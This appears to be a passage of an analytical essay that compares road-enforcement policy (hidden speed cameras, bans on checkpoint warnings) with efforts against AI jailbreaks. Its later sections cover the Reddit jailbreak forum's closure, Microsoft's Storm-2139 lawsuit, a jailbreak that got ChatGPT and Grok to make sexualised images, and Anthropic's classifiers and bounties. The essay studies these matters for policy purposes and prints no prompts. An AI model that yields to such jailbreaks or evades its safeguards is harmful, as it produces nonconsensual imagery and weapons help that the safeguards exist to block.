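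Fixed cameras prevent crashes nearby. Road Safety GB's *Speed cameras deliver 'significant reduction in road traffic accidents'* (2017) reports a study led by Daniel Graham of Imperial College London that found an average of 30% fewer collisions at 771 English camera sites. *How effective are speed cameras and average speed checks?*, a fact sheet from the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, includes a summary of many studies that puts the reduction at 19% for all crashes and 21% for serious and fatal ones.

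These estimates are hard to make because authorities usually install cameras where there have been many crashes. Slides published by the International Transport Forum list the British government's criteria from 2000 to 2007, which included four fatal or serious-injury collisions per kilometre in three years. Suppose that 1,000 one-kilometre stretches are equally dangerous and average two such collisions every three years. By chance alone, about 143 of them will have four or more, with an average of 4.5. Over the next three years, those 143 stretches will average two, a fall of 56% without any cameras.

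Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Graham's team accounted for it by comparing the camera sites with 4,787 randomly chosen points in the same areas. They combined a model of where authorities place cameras with a model of how many collisions to expect, which gives the right answer if either model is correct. The comparison still depends on the team having data on whatever made the camera sites different.

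New rules to make Britain's speed cameras conspicuous took effect in July 2002. Three months later, a minister told Parliament that early reports suggested better compliance at the yellow fixed cameras, according to Hansard (2002). The rules also barred police from putting warning signs on roads without cameras, so signs alone could not serve as decoys. Critics replied that speeds might fall only within 200 yards of a camera, though that may be the stretch that matters if the camera stands at a dangerous bend.

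### New Zealand's hidden cameras

New Zealand had used visible mobile speed cameras since 1993, only on signposted stretches of road, most of which had a record of speed-related crashes. In mid-1997, police in one of the country's four regions began hiding the cameras on roads with a 100 km/h limit, with publicity about the change. *The relative effectiveness of a hidden versus a visible speed camera programme* (Keall, Povey and Frith, 2001) compared the first year of hidden cameras in that region with the rest of the country, where cameras stayed visible.

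Visible cameras mainly affected speeds and crashes on the signposted stretches, while hidden cameras affected them on all roads with the 100 km/h limit. According to the Controller and Auditor-General, average speeds on these roads fell by 1.3 km/h during the trial. The 85th percentile, the speed that 15% of vehicles exceed, fell by 4.3 km/h, so the fastest drivers seem to have slowed the most. Over two years the crash rate fell by 11% and the number of casualties by 19%. There were also 9% fewer casualties per crash than in the rest of the country, as one would expect from crashes at lower speeds.

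The changes in speed and crashes are roughly consistent. The New Zealand Ministry of Justice's *Speed Limit Enforcement* cites a study of 1996 to 2002 in which a 1 km/h reduction in average speed was associated with 13% fewer injury crashes. At that rate, a fall of 1.3 km/h would mean about 17% fewer, somewhat more than the trial found. The study's data overlap with the trial's, so this is only a check on whether the result is plausible.

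Hiding the cameras also quadrupled the number of speeding tickets. That was bound to happen at first, since drivers who can't see a camera don't brake for it. As a result, nobody can say how much of the improvement came from drivers not knowing where the cameras were and how much from the extra fines. A government that hides its cameras will get both effects, so the combined result is still useful for policy.

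Ryall, an opposition politician quoted in Scoop's *Poll-driven speed camera policy won't work*, raised a more awkward objection, that police had put a special road safety team on the region's roads at the same time. Such a team could also slow traffic over a wide area, and comparing the region with the rest of the country would not remove that effect. The trial was not randomised and covered only one region. It also took place before drivers had warning apps, so it shows what hidden cameras could do when news of their location spread slowly.

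In 2000, an independent review of road safety spending estimated that hidden cameras on open roads nationwide would prevent about 30 deaths and 570 injuries a year. New Zealand then had more than 450 road deaths a year. The government rejected the proposal. Ryall said ministers had scrapped the trial because it did not reduce speeds or save lives, but Keall and colleagues found the opposite.

New Zealand returned to the idea in 2004 with cameras that police could use "anywhere, anytime". Scoop's *Road deaths for April-May lowest on record* reports 55 deaths in the first two months, compared with an average of 84 in the same months of the previous five years. A drop that large is unlikely to be pure chance, but two months of deaths cannot show what caused it. Camera tickets did not increase this time, which the director of the safety agency took as a sign that drivers had slowed down.

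In 1989 the Australian state of Victoria began a camera programme that put demerit points on drivers' licences as well as fining them, whereas New Zealand's camera offences carried only a fine. The share of Victorian drivers more than 10 km/h over the limit fell from 15% to less than 2%. Victoria also hid its cameras, advertised heavily and threatened repeat offenders with the loss of their licence, so here too it is hard to tell how much each measure contributed.

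### Warning signs in New South Wales

In 2018 the Audit Office of New South Wales criticised the state's mobile speed cameras for visiting few locations, some of them often, and for operating for short hours behind several warning signs. It concluded that these choices had made the programme less effective at its main purpose, discouraging speeding across the whole road network. The Centre for Road Safety's *Mobile Speed Camera Operations in Other Australian Jurisdictions* warned that with so few sites, drivers could learn where it was safe to speed. The auditors did find fewer fatal and serious crashes at the 30 best-performing locations, but choosing the best performers afterwards favours places where crashes fell by chance.

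The government announced in November 2020 that it would remove the signs. CarExpert reported that they stood 250 metres ahead of the cameras and would come down over 12 months, while camera hours rose from 7,000 to 21,000 a month. Citing modelling from Monash University, the government said the changes could save up to 43 lives and prevent 600 serious injuries a year.

CarAdvice's *Warning signs for mobile speed cameras return to NSW* reports 361,896 tickets in 2021 for exceeding the limit by less than 10 km/h, about ten times as many as in 2020. The longer hours could account for part of the increase, and the state had also lowered the speed at which it issued tickets.

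Many drivers saw the change as a way to raise money. NRMA (2022) reported that speeding offences had brought in $75 million in a financial year, $47 million of it from low-range speeding. Politicians also objected that drivers learned of an offence only when the fine arrived two weeks later. This criticism is also fair on safety grounds, because a driver who doesn't know about a camera has no reason to slow down that day.

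The government gave way in stages. It put up 1,000 permanent signs in August 2021, and in December it promised rooftop signs on the camera cars by April 2022. In October 2022 it agreed to restore the portable signs on the road. NSW Government's *NSW mobile speed camera program now most transparent in Australia* (2023) explains that the old signs were too big for the new cars, which delayed the work. The whole fleet could carry signs by late April 2023.

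| | May and June 2022 | May and June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Signs | On the camera car | Before, on and after the car |
| Fines | 55,387 | about 6,650 |
| Vehicles fined | 1 in 311 | 1 in 1,663 |

In *Fines plummet on return of warning signs for mobile speed cameras* (2023), the new NSW Government reported an 88% fall in fines and presented it as proof that signs make drivers slow down. The figures imply that the cameras checked about 17 million vehicles in the first period and 11 million in the second, so part of the fall came from less checking. The share of checked vehicles that were fined still fell by 81%, but this reflects drivers' speed only at the cameras. A driver who brakes at the sign and speeds up a kilometre later would produce the same figures as one who has given up speeding.

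Crash data would settle the question, but nobody has properly evaluated it. Transport for NSW explained in its 2023 camera review that each site has a camera for only a few hours a month, on a random schedule, and that a thorough evaluation would come later. CarAdvice's *Warning signs return to mobile speed cameras in NSW after public backlash* pointed out that road deaths had risen while the signs were down. This is weak evidence against hidden cameras, because the pandemic was changing how much people drove.

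A fall in deaths would also have been hard to interpret. For programmes like those in Queensland and Ireland, the New Zealand Ministry of Justice gives a formula in which crashes are proportional to the amount of enforcement raised to the power −0.1054. If camera hours are the right measure of enforcement, tripling them would cut crashes by about 11% even if every sign stayed in place.

### When to announce a camera

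In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006), the economist Edward Lazear set out a theory of when police should reveal where they are. He used speeding as a metaphor for school exams, in which announcing the questions makes pupils learn those answers and little else, but the argument applies equally well to roads.

Suppose there are 100 stretches of road and, as in the earlier examples, speeding on one stretch is worth 50 to a driver and the fine is 1,000. If police announce where the cameras are, drivers obey the limit on those stretches and speed on all the others. If police hide the cameras but drivers know how many there are, the risk is the same on every stretch. Drivers then obey the limit everywhere if the expected fine is above 50, and nowhere if it is below 50.

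| Cameras | Expected fine per stretch if hidden | Stretches obeyed if hidden | Stretches obeyed if announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| 6 | 60 | 100 | 6 |

Police with only three cameras do better to announce where they are, because hiding them makes the chance of being caught at any one place too low to deter anybody. If they have six, hiding them works far better. Lazear draws the same conclusion for schools. Pupils who find learning difficult need to know exactly what the test will cover, while more able pupils will learn more if they aren't told.

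Drivers differ, of course. Let p be the share of stretches with a camera and D(p) the share of drivers whom a risk of p deters. Announced cameras produce obedience on a share p of the road, and hidden ones persuade a share D(p) of drivers to obey everywhere. Hiding is therefore better when

D(p) > p

If half the drivers gain 20 from speeding on a stretch and the rest gain 80, three hidden cameras deter the first half on all 100 stretches, while three announced cameras deter everyone on only three. As in the crackdown theory of Eeckhout and colleagues, announcing locations doesn't deter more speeding if each increase in risk deters fewer people than the last. In that case D(p), the share of drivers that hidden cameras deter, is at least p, the share of stretches where announced cameras deter everyone.

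A warning app shows its users where hidden cameras are. This does harm where hiding the cameras was deterring speeding. But where cameras are too few to deter anyone, an app may help slightly, because its users will slow down at the cameras.

The simple version assumes that all stretches of road are equally dangerous, which favours hiding the cameras. Britain's fixed cameras had to go where serious collisions had already happened, so the small share of the road they covered could contain a much larger share of the danger. Announcing the cameras makes sense if that share of the danger is greater than D(p), the share of drivers whom hidden cameras would deter.

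New Zealand's hidden cameras may have been too few to deter a driver who cared only about time and money. Driving at 115 km/h instead of 100 saves 4.7 seconds per kilometre, which is worth 2.6 cents to a driver who values an hour at $20. The fine in 2002 was $80, so one fine for every 3,000 km of speeding should have been enough to deter such a driver. But the official targets for camera hours meant that, on average, only about six mobile cameras were operating at any moment in a country with 92,000 km of road. They stood on busier and more dangerous roads than average, so drivers met them more often than if they had been spread evenly across the country.

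Yet speeds fell across the region. The most likely explanation is that drivers overestimated the risk, as they seem to do with drink-driving checkpoints. The public did believe during the trial that speed enforcement had increased. If so, D should depend on what drivers believe about p, which is why hidden cameras need publicity.

New South Wales wanted the broad deterrence that hidden cameras can provide, but before 2020 it announced its cameras with signs. Its 21,000 camera hours a month were equivalent to about 29 cameras running day and night across the state. We don't know whether that was enough to meet the condition for hiding them, because the state restored the signs before anyone had measured speeds or crashes away from the cameras. Montgomery County, Maryland, used an approach between hidden and announced cameras. *Effects of automated speed enforcement in Montgomery County, Maryland,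 on vehicle speeds* describes how, from 2012, the county periodically moved its cameras along a stretch of road, so a driver could know which road to be careful on without knowing exactly where to brake.

### Measuring speed between two points

An average-speed camera system measures a vehicle's speed over a whole stretch of road. One camera reads the number plate and records the time, and a second camera further along does the same. A computer matches the two readings and divides the distance between the cameras by the time taken. Monitoring an AI account over time similarly tracks behaviour across a period instead of at a single moment.

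A driver must take at least six minutes to cover a 10 km section with a limit of 100 km/h. A driver who covers the first 8 km at 130 km/h uses 3 minutes 42 seconds, which leaves 2 minutes 18 seconds for the last 2 km. To pass the second camera legally, that driver must slow to about 52 km/h.

| Enforcement on the 10 km section | Shortest time without a fine, at up to 130 km/h |
|---|---|
| None | 4 min 37 s |
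| One fixed camera at a known place | 4 min 41 s |
| Average-speed cameras at known places | 6 min 0 s |

Driving the section between the two cameras without a fine takes at least six minutes, so speeding through the first part saves no time. An app can show every user exactly where both cameras are, but drivers still have to keep their average speed within the limit to avoid a fine. Hiding the cameras would add little because they already check every vehicle on the section, so authorities can announce them and benefit from the warnings.

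The best-known British evaluation is *The Effectiveness of Average Speed Cameras in Great Britain* (Owen, Ursachi and Allsop, 2016), written for the RAC Foundation, a motoring research charity. By the end of 2015, Britain had at least 50 stretches of road with permanent average-speed cameras, covering 255 miles in all. According to ITS International, the evaluation used official collision records to compile a monthly collision history for 25 sites covering almost 300 km of road.

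RAC Foundation's *Average reduction of 36% in death and serious injury collisions* reports that fatal and serious collisions fell by 36% on average after cameras were installed, and that all injury collisions fell by 16%. Both figures are adjusted for national trends and natural variation, including the tendency of sites with unusually many collisions to improve by chance. Monthly histories help with this adjustment because they show whether the period just before the cameras arrived was unusually bad for that road. The adjustment is still statistical, and no authority assigned the cameras at random.

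SWOV reports larger effects from a separate summary of studies, with 30% fewer crashes overall and 56% fewer serious and fatal ones. In both sets of figures, the worst crashes fell most. This is consistent with *A Review of International Speed Enforcement Policies and Practices*, which describes both the risk and the severity of crashes as rising exponentially with speed. Research on average-speed enforcement also generally finds high compliance and less difference in speed between vehicles. The gap between 36% and 56% calls for caution about the exact size of the benefit, and SWOV does not explain in its short summary how the studies behind the higher figure dealt with regression to the mean.

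Average-speed cameras are hard to compare with fixed ones when the two are on different roads. A study by Lahrmann and colleagues avoids this problem by looking at British roads where authorities replaced fixed cameras with average-speed ones. *Install automated section speed enforcement system*, an entry in the CMF Clearinghouse database of road safety measures, gives a 70% reduction in crashes after the change, with a standard error that implies a range of roughly 48 to 92%. Regression to the mean may be a smaller problem here, since the years of frequent crashes that led to the fixed cameras were probably long past, unless a new run of crashes prompted the replacement. But a 70% reduction is so much larger than the other estimates that it probably reflects something particular about those roads.

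Drivers can still evade average-speed cameras in some ways. A driver who already planned to stop for coffee can speed before and after the stop, because the system counts the break as driving time. Someone who joins or leaves the road between the cameras passes only one of them. These gaps depend on the road's layout, and authorities can narrow them by adding cameras at junctions.

Drivers can also speed before the first camera and after the last, or take another road. The British figures cover only the stretches with cameras, so they would not include crashes that moved elsewhere. Longer sections make this kind of evasion harder, but 255 miles was a very small part of Britain's road network.

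The cameras also depend on identifying the vehicle, which a covered, altered or stolen number plate can prevent. Sharing that method would help other drivers far more than sharing a camera's location, but tampering with a plate takes more effort than braking and is a separate offence that an ordinary patrol can spot. Even a genuine, visible plate does not guarantee a fine. When the Controller and Auditor-General examined New Zealand's ordinary speed cameras, police were sending notices to only 58.6% of the drivers caught speeding, compared with over 85% in Victoria, partly because they acted only when they were certain of enforcing the penalty. With a fine of 1,000 and a benefit of 50, as in the earlier examples, a 58.6% chance of a penalty would still mean an expected fine of 586, well above the benefit.

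## Bans on sharing warnings and jailbreaks

Average-speed cameras still work when every driver knows where they are, but an ordinary drink-driving checkpoint may not, so some governments have tried to stop people from sharing warnings about police. Companies have taken similar action over jailbreaks. Reddit closed a large forum where people shared them, and Microsoft sued a group it accuses of selling illicit access to AI models.

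### Police warnings in the United States

In 2011 a group of US senators asked smartphone companies to ban apps that showed drink-driving checkpoints. Several companies complied, according to *DUI Checkpoints*, a blog post by SCRAM Systems, which sells alcohol monitors. Waze, a navigation app owned by Google, lets users report police sightings to each other. In February 2019 New York City's police sent Google a letter warning that people who posted checkpoint locations might be committing a crime. Waze replied that the reports make roads safer because drivers change their behaviour when they know police are near.

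A request like the senators' has no legal force, but it can keep an app off most phones if the few companies that run app stores agree. Drivers can still post the same warnings on a Facebook page or in a group chat.

New York's police also faced an awkward precedent from 1977, when the state's highest court ruled in *People v. Case* that a driver who warned others of a radar checkpoint over CB radio had not obstructed the government. Twenty years later, as Denning recounts, the same court ruled the opposite way on a boy who cycled past a shop during an undercover drug purchase, shouting that the police were coming. The boy was interfering with one operation against particular suspects, while the CB message went to any driver listening.

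Federal courts have since protected some roadside warnings as free speech. In *Elli v. City of Ellisville* (2014), a judge in Missouri ordered a city to stop penalising drivers who flashed their headlights to warn of a speed trap. The judge reasoned that these drivers were telling others to obey the law. This was a preliminary order from a trial court, so it did not bind courts elsewhere.

*Friend v. Gasparino* (2023), a federal appeals court case, began in April 2018, when police in Stamford, Connecticut, were looking for drivers using their phones. Michael Friend stood down the street with a sign that read "Cops Ahead". An officer took the sign, and Friend held up another a block further away. The officer then arrested Friend, who was held on $25,000 bail until a commissioner reduced it to zero at 1:30 the next morning. Prosecutors dropped the charge, and the ABA Journal reports that they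 thought Friend had helped the police, because drivers put down their phones when they saw the signs.

A trial judge had ruled that the "Cops Ahead" sign was not protected because it expressed no opinion on a matter of public significance. The appeals court disagreed. It revived Friend's claims against the officer and sent them back to the lower court, but upheld the judgment in favour of the city, according to Midpage's *Friend v. Gasparino*. The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, notes in *"Cops Ahead" Sign Protected by First Amendment* that the decision rests partly on the wording of Connecticut's statutes. Another state might write a narrower law that courts would uphold.

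In both federal cases, drivers could respond to the warning by obeying the law, either by slowing down or by putting away their phones. A drunk driver warned of a checkpoint cannot sober up before reaching it, and can only stop driving or take another road. Denning mentions that police reportedly charged an Ohio man over a sign that warned drivers of a checkpoint ahead and told them to "turn now". Neither *Elli* nor *Friend* settles whether the Constitution protects that sort of advice.

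### France's temporary blackouts

French law makes much the same distinction, letting the authorities hide reports of drink and drug checks but not of speed checks. The government explained why in a written answer to a member of parliament, *Système d'information aux services électroniques d'aide à la conduite* (Assemblée nationale). Reporting a speed check makes drivers slow down, which is what the police want, whereas reporting a breath test helps the people they are trying to catch. Drivers affected by alcohol or drugs are involved in 40% of fatal crashes.

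France reached this position after several broader attempts had failed. The *Commentaire Décision n° 2021-948 QPC du 24 novembre 2021* (2021), from France's constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel, traces the history. France has banned radar detectors since 1975. When drivers began sharing camera locations through electronic devices, the government announced in 2011 that it would ban those too, then signed an agreement with the manufacturers, who would stop showing exact locations and instead mark "danger zones" at least 4 km long on motorways, 2 km on other roads outside towns and 300 metres in towns. Two lawyers objected that this changed little, since every camera would still be in a zone, even though a zone might not contain a camera.

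A longer zone makes a warning less useful for evasion, because the driver has to slow down for more of the road. Slowing from 130 km/h to a hypothetical limit of 110 km/h throughout a 4 km zone adds about 20 seconds. A driver who knew the camera's exact position could slow down for only a few hundred metres and lose a second or two. The zone works a little like a short stretch of average-speed enforcement, although a driver can still ignore it and brake late.

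The courts then narrowed what remained of the ban. In 2013 France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, held that the rules covered devices made for giving warnings, but not the act of warning someone. In 2016 the highest criminal court applied the same reasoning to people who had posted speed-check locations in a social media group, and ruled that posting them was not the same as possessing or using a detector.

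The present law dates from December 2019. At the request of police, the prefect, who represents the government in each area, can order navigation services to stop passing on users' reports around a checkpoint. An order can last up to two hours for alcohol and drug tests, and up to 12 hours for certain identity checks, vehicle searches and hunts for suspects. It can apply up to 10 km from the checkpoint in the countryside and up to 2 km in a built-up area. Users can still send reports, but the service must not show them to anyone else. A company that disobeys risks a fine of €30,000, and the people responsible risk two years in prison.

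The blackout area is too large to reveal the checkpoint's position. A circle with a radius of 10 km covers about 314 square kilometres, which would usually include many roads. A driver who noticed that reports had vanished would learn that there was a checkpoint somewhere in the area, which is roughly what Tennessee's police told the newspapers. A two-hour blackout would have been long enough to hide one of Tennessee's 90-minute checkpoints, but not one of the three-hour checkpoints in Rajasthan.

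The original version of France's ban made navigation services hide almost everything, including reports of accidents, on all but national roads. On national roads, they could still warn of dangers such as an obstacle or a slippery surface. In 2021 the Conseil constitutionnel struck out the words that limited this exception to national roads and upheld the rest, so safety warnings can now continue on all roads.

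The power had existed in law since November 2021, but in July 2023 the government said that it was not yet in use. Police needed a secure system for sending the blackout areas to the app companies, and developers had not started building it. Caution was reasonable because every order gives private companies advance knowledge of where police are working. Because of the delay, the law could have affected drink-driving in its first three and a half years only through publicity.

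The French company Coyote, whose service competes with Waze, challenged the rules. In June 2026 the EU's highest court ruled that a member state can impose such a ban even on services based elsewhere in the EU (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Information society services*, 2026). Except in urgent cases, the state must first ask the service's home country to act and then notify that country and the European Commission. A two-hour checkpoint would end before this exchange could finish, so the rules would presumably work for foreign services only if France could obtain clearance in advance. The Conseil d'État must now decide whether the French rules meet the conditions. The European ruling cannot be appealed, according to Courthouse News Service's *France can demand porn-site age checks and limit police alerts*.

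The court also considered whether a service is responsible for what its users report. EU law exempts a company from this responsibility if it merely stores other people's information without controlling it. Law firm De Bandt's note *Joined cases WebGroup (C-188/24) and Coyote (C-190/24)* explains that a company can lose the exemption if it uses an algorithm to select and rank reports in its own interest, even if no employee reads them. Coyote's software combined users' reports and filtered out unconfirmed ones. The court left it to the French judges to decide whether that amounted to control.

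### Rules in other countries

Other countries have chosen different targets. Politis' *Cyprus Weighs Limits on Real-Time Police Alerts After EU Court Ruling* compares several of them.

| Country | Main target | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| France | Navigation services | Temporary blackouts around certain checks |
| Germany | Drivers | No use of camera warnings while driving |
| Greece | Large messaging groups | Action against groups that share roadblocks and breath tests |
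| Switzerland | Drivers and suppliers | No use or distribution of warning systems |

The Swiss rule is the strictest, but for years it had little effect on Waze. Smith (2026), in *Waze Disabled This Popular Feature In Some European Countries*, reports that Waze turned off police reports in Switzerland and Liechtenstein in August 2026, 13 years after the law took effect. Waze can turn off the reports based on a phone's location, so visitors lose them too.

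Nobody has yet shown that any of these bans reduced crashes. The Swiss change could offer a useful test, because one popular source of warnings disappeared across two countries in a single month. Researchers could compare changes in drink-driving and speeding there with trends in neighbouring countries. They would also need to know how many drivers switched to another app or a messaging group. Greece's experience suggests that some would, since messaging groups with thousands of members already shared warnings there.

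### Reddit's closure of r/ChatGPTJailbreak

In December 2025 Reddit closed r/ChatGPTJailbreak, a forum that had supplied 225 of the jailbreaks in the Shen collection. PiunikaWeb, a technology news site, put the forum's membership at more than 229,000. Members received no warning, and visitors saw only a notice that the forum had broken Rule 8, which forbids interfering with the normal use of Reddit.

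Reddit did not explain how the forum had done that. PiunikaWeb mentions speculation that some prompts threatened Reddit's data-sharing deals with AI companies, but offers no evidence. The rule doesn't mention AI safeguards, so the closure doesn't show that Reddit bans sharing jailbreaks in general.

The forum had also attracted attention for sexual images. WIRED's *Google’s and OpenAI’s Chatbots Can Strip Women in Photos Down to Bikinis*, published that month, described a thread in which users discussed making images of women in revealing clothes. Many of the women were entirely artificial, but one user posted a photograph of a woman in a sari and asked others to replace her clothes with a bikini, and somebody did. *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes* (Mwende, 2025) describes the thread as a hub where users exchanged prompts and techniques.

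Reddit removed the request and the fake image after WIRED asked about them, and said its rules prohibit intimate images made without consent. It closed the forum under a different rule. WIRED's questions may have contributed to the closure, but neither WIRED nor Reddit has said so.

According to PiunikaWeb, members moved to Discord servers, and some took their prompts to decentralised platforms, where no single company can remove them. It gives no figures, so it is unclear how many of the 229,000 members moved. At about the same time, the social network X announced terms of service, effective 15 January 2026, that forbid jailbreaking and allow X to close the accounts of people who do it.

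Reddit had seen a similar migration in 2018, when it banned r/deepfakes, a forum for fake pornographic videos of celebrities. The forum had more than 91,000 subscribers, according to The Week's *Deepfakes*. Some members had thought they were safe because they stored the videos on other sites. Vice reported that others were already setting up new communities elsewhere. Twitter, Pornhub and the image host Gfycat had also announced bans, which left members fewer places to go.

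### What happens after a forum closes

*You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan et al., 2017) measured the effects of closing another kind of forum. In 2015, Reddit banned two hateful communities, one that mocked fat people and one that was racist. More of their members than expected then stopped using Reddit. Those who stayed cut their hate speech by at least 80%, and the forums they moved to did not become noticeably more hateful. The study covered only Reddit, so it could not show what the people who left did on other sites.

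In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) studied two communities that had moved from Reddit to their own websites: supporters of Donald Trump from r/The_Donald, and members of r/Incels, a forum for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate. Both communities shrank, with fewer posts, active users and newcomers. But the posts of the former r/The_Donald users showed more signs of hostility and radicalisation than before.

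A smaller community can do more harm than a larger one if its content becomes extreme enough. Suppose a forum has 10,000 posts a month, of which 100, or 1%, are dangerous. If closing it reduces activity to 3,000 posts a month, there will be fewer dangerous posts only if they make up less than 3.3% of the total. At 2% there would be 60, so the ban would have helped, but at 4% there would be 120.

How well these results apply to jailbreaks is uncertain. A hateful post does harm when somebody reads it, so fewer posts and readers should mean less harm. The harm from a jailbreak depends on what people do with it, and one working copy is enough for anyone who can find it. A ban probably does most to stop casual users. Most accounts in the Shen collection posted only one jailbreak, and such people may not bother to follow a forum to a new site. The few who keep refining prompts for months have more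 reason to move.

Losing the casual users would still matter, because they make up most of the N in the earlier calculation of shared cost and their comments help others find out which prompts work. But if the most skilled members move to private servers, developers may take longer to discover their methods. To judge the effect of closing r/ChatGPTJailbreak, researchers would need to compare how many people used jailbreaks, and how long each jailbreak lasted, before and after the closure. Nobody has published such a comparison.

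### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

Microsoft targeted suppliers rather than a forum. In December 2024 it sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia over misuse of its Azure OpenAI Service, which gives business customers access to OpenAI's models. Microsoft calls the wider group Storm-2139. The court unsealed the case in mid-January 2025, according to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*. In February Microsoft named four defendants, who appear to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

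Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a division of labour much like the one among people who share jailbreaks. Creators wrote the software, providers adapted and supplied it, often with several levels of service and price, and users made images with it. The group allegedly collected customers' publicly exposed login credentials, used them to get into AI services and resold the access. Buyers also received detailed instructions for producing forbidden material, including nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities.

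Microsoft's *Proposed Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the defendants produced thousands of harmful images. It makes claims under four federal laws:

- The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers unauthorised access to computers.
- The Digital Millennium Copyright Act covers circumvention of technical protections.
- The Lanham Act covers trademarks and false association.
- The Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act covers organised criminal enterprises.

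Two further claims under Virginia law concern interference with Microsoft's property and contracts. The court had not ruled on these allegations when Microsoft proposed the new complaint, but it had issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction that let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on. Microsoft was also preparing to refer people to criminal investigators in the United States and abroad. To avoid complicating a possible criminal case, it dropped its civil claims against one developer in Illinois but kept the right to bring them again.

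The lawsuit clearly worried some members. They speculated online about who the unnamed defendants were, and one posted what seemed to be another's real name. Several people whom Microsoft suspected of belonging to the group wrote to the company's lawyers to blame somebody else. Others published the lawyers' personal details. This reaction is evidence of fear and mistrust, which could make it harder for such a group to work together. Microsoft regards it as evidence of a powerful deterrent, but it doesn't show that the members stopped or that fewer people made abusive images.

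Ordinary users faced far less risk than the handful of people who ran the tools. According to one of the emails, a single service in the network had more than 3,500 users. Nobody has verified that figure, but if it is roughly right, the seven users whom Microsoft sued under aliases or as unknown persons equal about 0.2% of that number. With the penalty of 1,000 from the earlier examples, a user's expected penalty would be 2. The people who ran the tools were much more likely to be sued, but an American civil judgment may be hard to enforce against somebody in Iran or Vietnam.

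### Posting information and supplying a service

Microsoft's claims mostly concern stolen access and the software used to exploit it. A person who posts a jailbreak as text and tests it only on their own account may break the developer's terms of service but has not stolen anyone's credentials. French traffic law makes a similar distinction. Selling a radar detector can lead to two years in prison, but French courts allowed people to post speed-check locations in a social media group.

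Concentrating on services is also more practical, because a service needs accounts, a website and usually a way to take payment, and losing any one of them stops it, at least for a while. Microsoft could seize a website, but a court cannot recall text that thousands of people have copied. Services also help people with no skill or patience more than shared text does.

The distinction between sharing information and supplying a tool is less clear for jailbreaks than for radar detectors. Readers can paste a jailbreak straight into a chatbot, so posting the text comes close to supplying a working tool. Prompt websites fall between the two, especially those that let users vote on which jailbreaks work or run one for them at the press of a button. The reasoning in the Coyote case might make such a site responsible for content that it filters and ranks, but only if that content is illegal.

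### Should researchers publish jailbreaks?

Security researchers who publish a flaw usually want it repaired. A developer that expects bad publicity has more reason to act quickly, and other companies can check whether their own products have the same weakness. Publication also lets outsiders test the researcher's claim instead of having to trust it. Criminals may already know about the flaw, in which case secrecy mainly keeps it from the public.

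But publishing a jailbreak immediately makes it available to people who could never have found it themselves. The developer's fix may also be too narrow. When OpenAI blocked well-known prompts in 2023, small changes to the wording restored much of their effect. If the model is open-weight, the developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

Which side has the better argument depends largely on how quickly the developer repairs the flaw. Suppose that five people a day would use a private jailbreak, and that the developer would take 120 days to discover it, for 600 uses in all. If 200 people a day would use it once it was published, publication reduces the total only if the developer repairs the flaw in less than three days. The hypothetical company that Clymer and colleagues describe, which patches known jailbreaks every 24 hours, would meet that deadline, but OpenAI's repair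 in 2023 took months.

If the developer responds, reporting a jailbreak privately is better than publishing it or keeping it secret, because the flaw can be fixed sooner without spreading the jailbreak to more users. Some developers pay for these reports. If a developer ignores them, researchers may need to threaten publication to get an answer.

A case from 2026 shows why reporting a jailbreak to only one company may not be enough. Researchers at the security company Mindgard found a prompt that made ChatGPT produce gory and sexualised images. In the BBC's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, they said slightly altered versions still produced worrying results. The BBC saw the method work but did not publish the prompt. In July, Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported that the same jailbreak worked on Grok. If the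 researchers had published the prompt as soon as ChatGPT was safe, they would have exposed another company's product.

The BBC described the danger but withheld the text, much as Chen and colleagues suggested for victims of prompt injection. Microsoft likewise kept prompts and images out of its court filings. Withholding this material gives outsiders less to check, and readers still learn that somebody got past the safeguards. According to Stafford and Warr's theory, that knowledge alone could encourage imitation, although in the game Chen and colleagues studied, even the full text of an attack rarely turned peaceful players into attackers.

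## Classifiers, bounties and rapid patching

Publishing a jailbreak does less harm if few people can find one and the developer fixes the flaw quickly. Since early 2025, Anthropic has worked on both for a narrow group of requests, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It adds classifiers to its Claude models to make jailbreaks take longer to find, pays people who report them, and retrains the classifiers to block known jailbreaks.

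### Turning written rules into a filter

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version. The developers begin with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not help with. The rules permit a recipe for mustard, for example, but not one for mustard gas. Claude then helps write many invented requests and answers for each category. The developers translate these into other languages and rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the training data includes the same forbidden content in many forms. They also add harmless questions written by a contractor, to reduce false positives. They use this data to train two classifiers, one for requests and one for answers.

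These classifiers learn to recognise the forbidden subject, which is harder to disguise than the wording of known jailbreaks, which OpenAI's 2023 safeguard seems to have reacted to. The developers can also change the rules and generate new examples to cover something else.

In an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, 86% succeeded against Claude alone and 4.4% against Claude with the classifiers. But a test with a fixed list of prompts doesn't measure what happens when a person is blocked and tries something different.

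### The first tests with people

Anthropic first ran a private bounty on a prototype. It invited 405 people and offered up to $15,000 for a single method that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. About 183 of them participated actively, meaning they sent at least 15 requests and were blocked at least three times. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months, and nobody succeeded.

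The prototype was not ready for ordinary users, because it refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computing. An updated version added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

In February 2025 Anthropic opened the updated system to the public for a week and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Almost 14,000 people tried. The 339 who got past the first question spent a combined total of about 3,700 hours on the challenge. On the third day Anthropic announced prizes of $10,000 for the first person to get all eight answers and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

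Nobody answered all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline-universal one. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

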